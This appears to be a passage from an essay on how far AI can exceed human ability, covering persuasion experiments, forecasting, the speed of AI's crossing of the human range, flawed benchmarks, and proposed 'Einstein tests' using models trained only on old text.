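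Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the opinion shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by humans had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had an effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

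### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would have little room to surpass people at persuasion. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, but attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. In many other areas, they argue, people already do about as well as possible, because much of the remaining error comes from randomness in the world and can't be avoided.

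They predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

A critic's essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says that Narayanan and Kapoor's empirical predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. For persuasion, this claim goes further than the evidence. People give up nothing when they change their minds about a policy in a survey. Giving away part of a £1 bonus does cost them money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had considered an almost identical test in advance, with a £20 bonus, and rejected it because people often donate to charity of their own accord. Their prediction still stands as they worded it, because nothing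 in Hackenburg's experiments required anyone to do something harmful to themselves.

The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasion, the AI could not have moved opinions 4 points further than the best of them. Its advantage came from speed, in a task that involves neither fast reactions nor long calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that people resist much harder when their own interests are at stake, which seems likely. They also admit they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, and slow typing might count as one. But if they allow for every human weakness that machines lack, their prediction becomes very hard to refute.

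For forecasting, the argument turns on how much of the error is really unavoidable. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

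and one who says 60% can expect 0.22. If good human forecasters are usually within ten percentage points of the truth, then even a perfect forecaster would beat them by only about 5%, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

But the 70% might only reflect what people have noticed. Suppose a better analyst could divide such events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 45% chance. The expected score would fall by 30%, to about 0.15. So the room for improvement depends on whether people have overlooked useful information, and nobody can learn that from human scores alone.

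An AI that won an open forecasting tournament would refute the prediction only if the questions were about geopolitics and its opponents included trained teams with tools. Even then, one season's win might be luck, because a few surprising events can decide who wins.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI can race past people, as it did in chess, in relatively few real tasks. Research mathematics now looks like a candidate, but as in chess, a computer can check the result, so a system can make an enormous number of attempts and keep what works. They also warn that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble the complicated work of a profession. Proving stated theorems and shifting a number in a survey are both easy to measure, so AI's success at them is weaker evidence about whether it could run a company or a ministry.

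They would probably add that Alpöge's proof came from a person working with an AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. But the person couldn't fully explain what the AI had done, and the Yang–Mills committee approved a proof it didn't claim to understand. If the human only chooses the problem and trusts the checker, we learn little about the human by comparing the machine with the pair.

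### From "village idiot" to Einstein

These results also bear on the claim that machines would pass quickly through the human range because human brains are so alike. In 2025 a user on X wrote that Yudkowsky's chart, which put only a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of what he called "youthful idealism".

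In his defense, he also said that the crossing had taken a little over five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He added that AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He pointed out that this was one of the few subjects on which his opponents had offered him a clear bet, and that he had won it. He probably meant a bet on how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which two systems did in 2025.

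Five years is much shorter than the decades that programs needed in chess or checkers, but much longer than some people had expected. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had said that AI would probably at some point make a local leap far beyond everything else, over weeks or hours. A former colleague from MIRI recalled a similar picture, in which AI would take at most months to go from being nearly useless at intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated such a "hard takeoff" with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

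An AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but this came two and a half years after GPT-4o, and nobody is building the ring. If GPT-4o counts as the village idiot and the AI of autumn 2026 as Einstein, AI crossed the gap between them in a little over 3% of Yudkowsky's 75 years. That supports his expectation that the crossing would be brief by historical standards, but not the idea that it would take weeks. Both endpoints are doubtful, however, because GPT-4o already knew far more than any person, and a model that can prove theorems may still be less reliable than a mediocre office worker.

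Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, predicted the timing more accurately. It expected AI to spend years, if not decades, only modestly ahead of people while gradually mastering harder tasks. It also suggested that AI's lead would be smaller on more open-ended and complex tasks. The mathematical proofs are some evidence against this, because finding them took open-ended exploration, but proofs are easy to check, so mathematics is a poor test.

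Some readers thought Yudkowsky had conceded more than he needed to. They took the chart to be about the vast space above Einstein, and the speed of recent progress is irrelevant to that. Yudkowsky replied that his concession was only about the time it takes to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He retracted nothing about the space above Einstein.

### Why the crossing took years

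One explanation for language models' slow progress through the range of human ability is that they learn by imitation. The internet holds a vast amount of writing by ordinary people and very little by geniuses. A model trained on it therefore reaches roughly ordinary competence within months, but each improvement after that needs new research or better data. If so, a system that learned in some other way might cross the human range as fast as Yudkowsky first imagined.

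This explains the sudden arrival of competent chatbots quite well, but it explains later progress less well. One critic replied that measures such as the length of the tasks that models can complete had kept rising smoothly, if anything faster than before. The proofs of 2026 are also hard to explain this way, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to imitate. Producing them took more than copying, though it may have involved combining techniques that people had published separately.

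Another suggestion is that AI models have been using knowledge to make up for limited intelligence. A model that has read almost everything can do well on many tasks with mediocre reasoning, just as a well-read student can beat a cleverer one in an exam. If performance rises more slowly with knowledge than with intelligence, machines that improve mainly by learning more will take longer to cross the range of human ability. Small differences between human brains could still account for the gap between ordinary people and geniuses.

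People learn from far fewer examples than current AI systems do. A beginner at chess or Go improves much more over 1,000 games than a program does. But researchers have had little reason to build programs that learn from few games, because programs can easily play more practice games. Larger networks also generally learn more from each example, and game-playing networks are perhaps 100 times smaller than language models, which some rough estimates put at 10 to 100 times smaller than a brain. People's advantage may therefore be due more to what engineers have tried so far than to a limit on what machines can do.

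The persuasion experiments fit this explanation best. The AI won by producing facts faster than anyone could, and was no better than a champion when it had to choose a few. Yang–Mills fits too, since the model could draw on Balaban's work. The Riemann proof fits less well, because every mathematician had access to the published literature and none of them could combine the relevant parts into a proof. Those parts may have been scattered over more fields than one person can learn.

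The simplest explanation is that human ability varies widely. The median person can't contribute anything to a Clay Millennium Prize problem, and on such tasks is closer to a chimpanzee than to Riemann. A machine that has reached the median may therefore have covered less than half the distance to the best humans, even though human brains are built much alike.

Leading language models share most of their design with mediocre ones, much as Einstein did with the village idiot, yet they can accomplish far more. One defender of the chart counted this in its favour. But companies needed years of research and many billions of dollars to find and pay for the differences. Even small improvements in design can take a lot of time and effort, which is roughly what Grace had argued about her rocket cars.

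All of these explanations may be partly right, but they may also all wrongly assume that there was a single range of human ability to cross. Models were better than nearly everyone at recalling facts before they could reliably count the letters in a word. By 2025 they could arguably do better than the least capable therapists or tutors, but few people would have trusted one to do an ordinary professional's whole job unsupervised. Such a system passes the village idiot at different times on different tasks, so there is no single date from which to measure how long the crossing takes.

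## Tests that could show how far beyond humans a machine can go

A machine that is ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others needs a separate test for each task. Human-written tests become less useful as the machine improves, because the people who write them have to know the answers. Suppose the answer key to a very hard exam is wrong on 10% of the questions. A machine that answers every question correctly scores 90%. An expert who correctly answers 95% of the questions where the key is right, and makes the same mistake as the key on half of the rest, scores 85.5% + 5% = 90.5%, which is higher than the machine's score.

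Faults in physics tests have understated how well AI models perform. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers from Yale University and elsewhere re-graded six widely used tests. Of 250 AI answers that had been counted as wrong, only 12 contained real errors in physics. The rest had been counted as wrong because of faults such as incorrect reference answers, ambiguous definitions and bad marking. One leading model had scored about 32% on a test called CritPt, but with four tries at each problem, it solved 94.4% of the 54 that remained after the review. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers had removed the flawed problems.

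Sky News Arabia describes another test, in which an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, so a far better model could have scored only one point more. In some cases where the model disagreed with the experts' solutions, the experts had made the mistake.

### Contests between machines

Two machines can compete at a level no human could judge, as long as fixed rules decide the winner. Chess engines already have ratings far above any person's. Outside games, machines could set problems for each other, since some problems are much easier to write than to solve. For example, a program can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly and challenge an opponent to recover them from the product. No computer in use today can do that, though checking an answer takes only one multiplication.

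A contest between machines measures only the gap between them, so someone still has to relate the result to human performance. Suppose machine A wins nine games in ten against the best human, and machine B wins nine in ten against A. The Elo formula multiplies the two 9-to-1 odds to get 81 to 1, which means B would be expected to win almost 99% of its games against the human. This prediction assumes that strength is a single quantity, which isn't always true. For example, the program that learned to trap KataGo beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but ordinary amateurs beat the program.

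### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Software can check a formal proof however difficult the theorem is. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system, which combined language models with the proof checker Lean, solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. But a problem can stay open that long because it is hard or because hardly anyone has tried it. A fairer test would fix the list of problems in advance, record how much effort experts had put into each, and report failures as well as successes.

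It would also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, a system that makes 10,000 attempts has about a 99.995% chance of finding a proof. Lean would reject the failed attempts, and someone who saw only the successful proof could not tell how poor the average attempt had been.

Forecasting can also test machines beyond what the testers know, because forecasts are scored against what later happens. But a fair comparison needs many questions. If the true chance of each event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score only 0.01 better per question than one who says 60%, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.092. The better forecaster's average lead would reach twice its standard error only after about (2 × 0.0917/0.01)² ≈ 336 independent questions.

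Testers could get results sooner by asking machines to predict events that have already happened, but language models may already know the outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reviews research which found that models recall economic figures even when researchers tell them to ignore everything after a certain date. A test avoids this problem only if it uses events that happen after the model's training.

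Predicting a new result is stronger evidence than explaining an old one, as Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues. General relativity explained a known drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century. It also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend by twice the Newtonian estimate, and observers of the 1919 eclipse confirmed this. A machine's predictions would need a similar test, in which it states them before anyone makes the measurement.

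The proof checker Lean can't settle whether a theory describes the real world, and settling that can take years. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a new approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. IO+ reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and that the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt".

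Experiments go faster when the machine runs them itself. The News International describes a Yale experiment in which Claude chooses laser pulses to fire at a rubidium atom and collects the data. One night can produce a week's worth of human work. To find out whether Claude also chooses better experiments than a human physicist, researchers would have to give the physicist the same number of runs.

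Teaching people a machine's ideas is another way to separate better thinking from faster thinking. If a machine is ahead because it has better concepts, people who learn those concepts should improve without thinking faster. Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried this with chess grandmasters, according to 72news.ru. She picked out concepts that the program AlphaZero used and people didn't, checked that a weaker network could learn them, and showed the grandmasters positions from games where AlphaZero had applied them. The grandmasters then solved more puzzles correctly, and their comments suggested they partly understood the ideas. So AlphaZero's lead did not come only from calculating faster. However, the method can only detect ideas that people can learn, and Kim acknowledges that science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle.

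### Performance against computing power

Researchers can also train a series of systems that differ mainly in computing power and plot how well each performs. If no mind can far surpass the best human, the curve should flatten near that level, even for systems with very different designs. If the curve keeps rising at the same rate past that level, as chess ratings roughly did, the best human is probably not near a limit.

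The scoring scale can make a curve of test scores bend even when the machine is not near its limit. Percentages stop at 100, and errors in the answer key make scores level off even earlier. A rise from 98% to 99% looks like the end of progress, although the error rate has halved. Learning by imitating people can also cause a bend. A curve without a bend shows that the limit is not close, but not how far away it is.

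### The Einstein test

Most of these tests use questions that someone has already posed, but Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of discovery. In the version that The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports, researchers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count an AI that did this as artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he doesn't think solving an existing conjecture is enough, because a new Einstein would have to come up with groundbreaking ones.

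According to NewsNowGR, Elon Musk objected that passing this test would show superintelligence, since Einstein was such an exception among humans. But passing would support only the claim that machines can match human genius, because a human has already done it. An earlier cutoff would better test whether machines can exceed human genius. A model that found general relativity from the text available in 1890 would be 25 years ahead of physicists, although some of that lead could still come from more thinking rather than better thinking.

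The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and by 1911 he had calculated that the Sun should bend starlight, though his value was half the correct one. A model that had read those papers would already have his starting point.

Several groups have trained models that could be early steps towards such a test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) cites Hassabis's question as one reason for the work. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, including Ranke-4B.

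| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B (2025) | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie (April 2026) | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM (June 2026) | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |

None of these models looks close to discovering relativity. On a set of hard school science questions, TypewriterLM got 27.9% right, when guessing would get about 25%. A modern model with 4 billion parameters got 51.6%. Levine and colleagues tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program in Python from a few examples. With 100 tries per problem, the models solved some, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie was shown a program that encoded a cipher and wrote the decoding program by changing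 a plus sign to a minus sign.

Part of the difficulty is a shortage of old text. Scanning software also makes many errors. For the same computing power, a model trained on its output achieves only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, or about 70% if the output is first given a simple cleaning. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but that estimate includes text from after 1911. Both talkie and TypewriterLM were also trained mainly on English, while Einstein published in German. If such a model failed the Einstein test, the failure would be very weak evidence about the limits of machines.

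A success would also be hard to trust, because it is difficult to keep later text out of the training data. The training text for talkie was supposed to end in 1930, but the model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a library catalogue that dated long-running series by their first year, which let later volumes through the filter. TypewriterLM correctly recalled only about 0.1% of the later events they tested, but also only 6.2% of the earlier ones, so the low figure may partly reflect poor recall in general.

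Information can also leak in less obvious ways. Before training, software called a tokenizer divides text into tokens, and it tends to give common words their own tokens. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that a tokenizer built from modern text therefore reveals which terms will later become common. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during training, and after this training an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Luo and colleagues avoided some of these leaks by allowing only training answers whose words, apart from basic grammatical ones, appeared in the old source text. The question can also leak information. For example, asking a model whether gravity might be the curvature of space gives away the main idea.

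### Making a model forget

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by training a modern model to forget one discovery. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed removing a result from a model, along with everything that would let the model reconstruct it from memory, and then asking the model to derive the result again in a way that software could check.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, using 20 well-known algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They trained each model not to reveal what it knew about an algorithm, then gave it 128 tries at programming problems that called for that algorithm. The strongest model reinvented Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths in 88% of its tries. But without hints, all three models failed every time on nine of the algorithms, including Strassen's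 method, which multiplies large matrices in fewer steps than the obvious way. With step-by-step hints, two of the models produced all 20 algorithms at least once, so they could still write the programs once they had the idea.

The successes may overstate what the models can invent, because the models probably did not forget completely. The failures are more informative about these models, but the models are far smaller than the systems that produced the proofs of 2026.

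### Wolf's straight-A student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that better scores on tests with known answers lead to discoveries. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf (2025) argues that a genius is not a better version of a good student. Wolf himself got top marks throughout school and was accepted by MIT for a PhD, but was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He says good students answer questions, while Einstein and Copernicus questioned what everyone else believed. He expected current methods to produce "a country of yes-men on servers" rather than Amodei's country of geniuses.

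Wolf applies this to move 37, a surprising and much-admired move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. He considers it a straight-A answer to a question set by the rules of Go, and says the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing Go itself. The proofs of 2026 refute his claim that language models hadn't generated any new knowledge, at least for current models. Because he also expected AI to soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, they don't refute his main argument.

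Some of Wolf's examples are weaker than he suggests. Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the university in Zurich, but he took it about two years early and did very well in mathematics and physics. Aristarchus had proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun some 1,800 years before Copernicus, so the idea was in the "training data" but unpopular. In the cohort studies, the children and teenagers with the highest scores later produced more patents and published more research. Being good at exams is not enough to make a genius, as Wolf's own career shows, but the two go together more often than his argument implies.

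In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but lack a way to invent new explanations. His example is general relativity, as The Decoder explains in *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. Machines usually learn by reducing errors, and Newton's theory had almost none. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with a hidden planet called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks an AI would have done the same. He also thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, which is a reason to choose a training cutoff before Einstein published them.

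Zahavy's argument applies to systems that only reduce prediction errors. But a system could also look for theories that are simpler or that resolve a conflict between two existing theories. Einstein faced such a conflict: Newton's gravity acts instantly, but special relativity allows no influence faster than light. It is unclear whether current models can find such theories on their own, and the Einstein test would be a way to find out.

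The test is also hard to mark when the data don't create a crisis for existing theory. Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz explained this by suggesting that moving objects shrink in the direction of travel, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts. An AI with a cutoff of 1904 would fail the test if it proposed Lorentz's theory rather than Einstein's, even though the evidence of the time didn't rule out Lorentz's.

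Wolf suggests testing models on a recent discovery that they can't know about, to see whether they start asking the right questions. Testers could also have models and scientists propose research questions, hide who proposed which, and later check which ones had led to useful findings. That would measure the skill Wolf cares about, but it would take years.

### Undecidable traits

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) found that it is not necessarily impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that nobody can decide in general whether a superintelligence would be safe, using results related to Rice's theorem. That theorem states that no program can take an arbitrary program and always decide whether the function it computes has a given property,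 unless every program has the property or none does. Fox found that the theorem doesn't in general apply to the traits he considered.

Practical tests are possible even where a trait is undecidable. Undecidability means that no single method gives the right answer for every possible machine, but engineers want to know about one particular machine, and they can accept strong evidence instead of proof. Time limits also help, because anyone can find out whether a program finishes within an hour by running it for an hour, even though no method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish.

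### How far each result would move the odds

The value of a test depends on how differently it would turn out if the limit were close or distant. Take theoretical physics, and suppose there are only two possibilities. Under *near*, the limit for any mind is just above the best human. Under *far*, it is far above. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

odds of far to near afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if far) / P(evidence if near).

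If we start with even odds that the limit on intelligence is far above human level or near it, von Neumann's existence raises the probability of a far limit only from 50% to 52%. Hsu puts von Neumann's ability at one in a billion, and we assume that 5 billion people have had enough schooling for such ability to be noticed. If the limit is far, about five of them should have it, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−5) ≈ 0.993. If the limit is near and halves the number of people at the very top, about 2.5 should have it, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.918. The ratio of the two chances is 1.08, which accounts for the small increase. If a near limit didn't thin out the top at all, von Neumann's existence wouldn't change the probability.

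The other likelihoods in this table are only illustrative:

| Evidence | Chance if far | Chance if near | Ratio | Probability of far afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann existed | 0.993 | 0.918 | 1.08 | 52% |
| Performance curve passes the best human without a bend | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 88% |
| Performance curve bends near the best human | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Model with a 1911 cutoff finds general relativity | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 60% |
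| Model with a 1911 cutoff fails | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Model with an 1890 cutoff finds general relativity | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 91% |
| Model with an 1890 cutoff fails | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 48% |

Hassabis's version of the Einstein test moves the odds very little, because a machine could match Einstein under either hypothesis. A pass on the 1890 version would be strong evidence, but only if the testers kept later text out of the training data. If undetected leaks added five percentage points to the chance of success under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 0.15/0.06 = 2.5, and a success would raise the probability of the "far" hypothesis to only 71%.

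The curve is the only test in the table that could seriously weaken the claim that machines can exceed humans. A bend in the curve would count most if it appeared both in systems that learned by practice and in those that imitated people, and if it persisted when researchers added data and computing power. It would also have to appear on a scale that can measure performance well above the best human's. A bend in physics would count against the claim for physics, and bends in many unrelated fields would count against the possibility of superintelligence.

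Other results could count against it. If ever larger systems forecast world events only slightly better than the best human teams, most of the remaining error would probably be unavoidable. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down their persuasive AI, it lost its lead over people. If machines also lost their lead on many other tasks when testers limited them to the amount of thinking a person can do, their advantage would seem to come from speed, and the multiplying claim would be enough to explain it.
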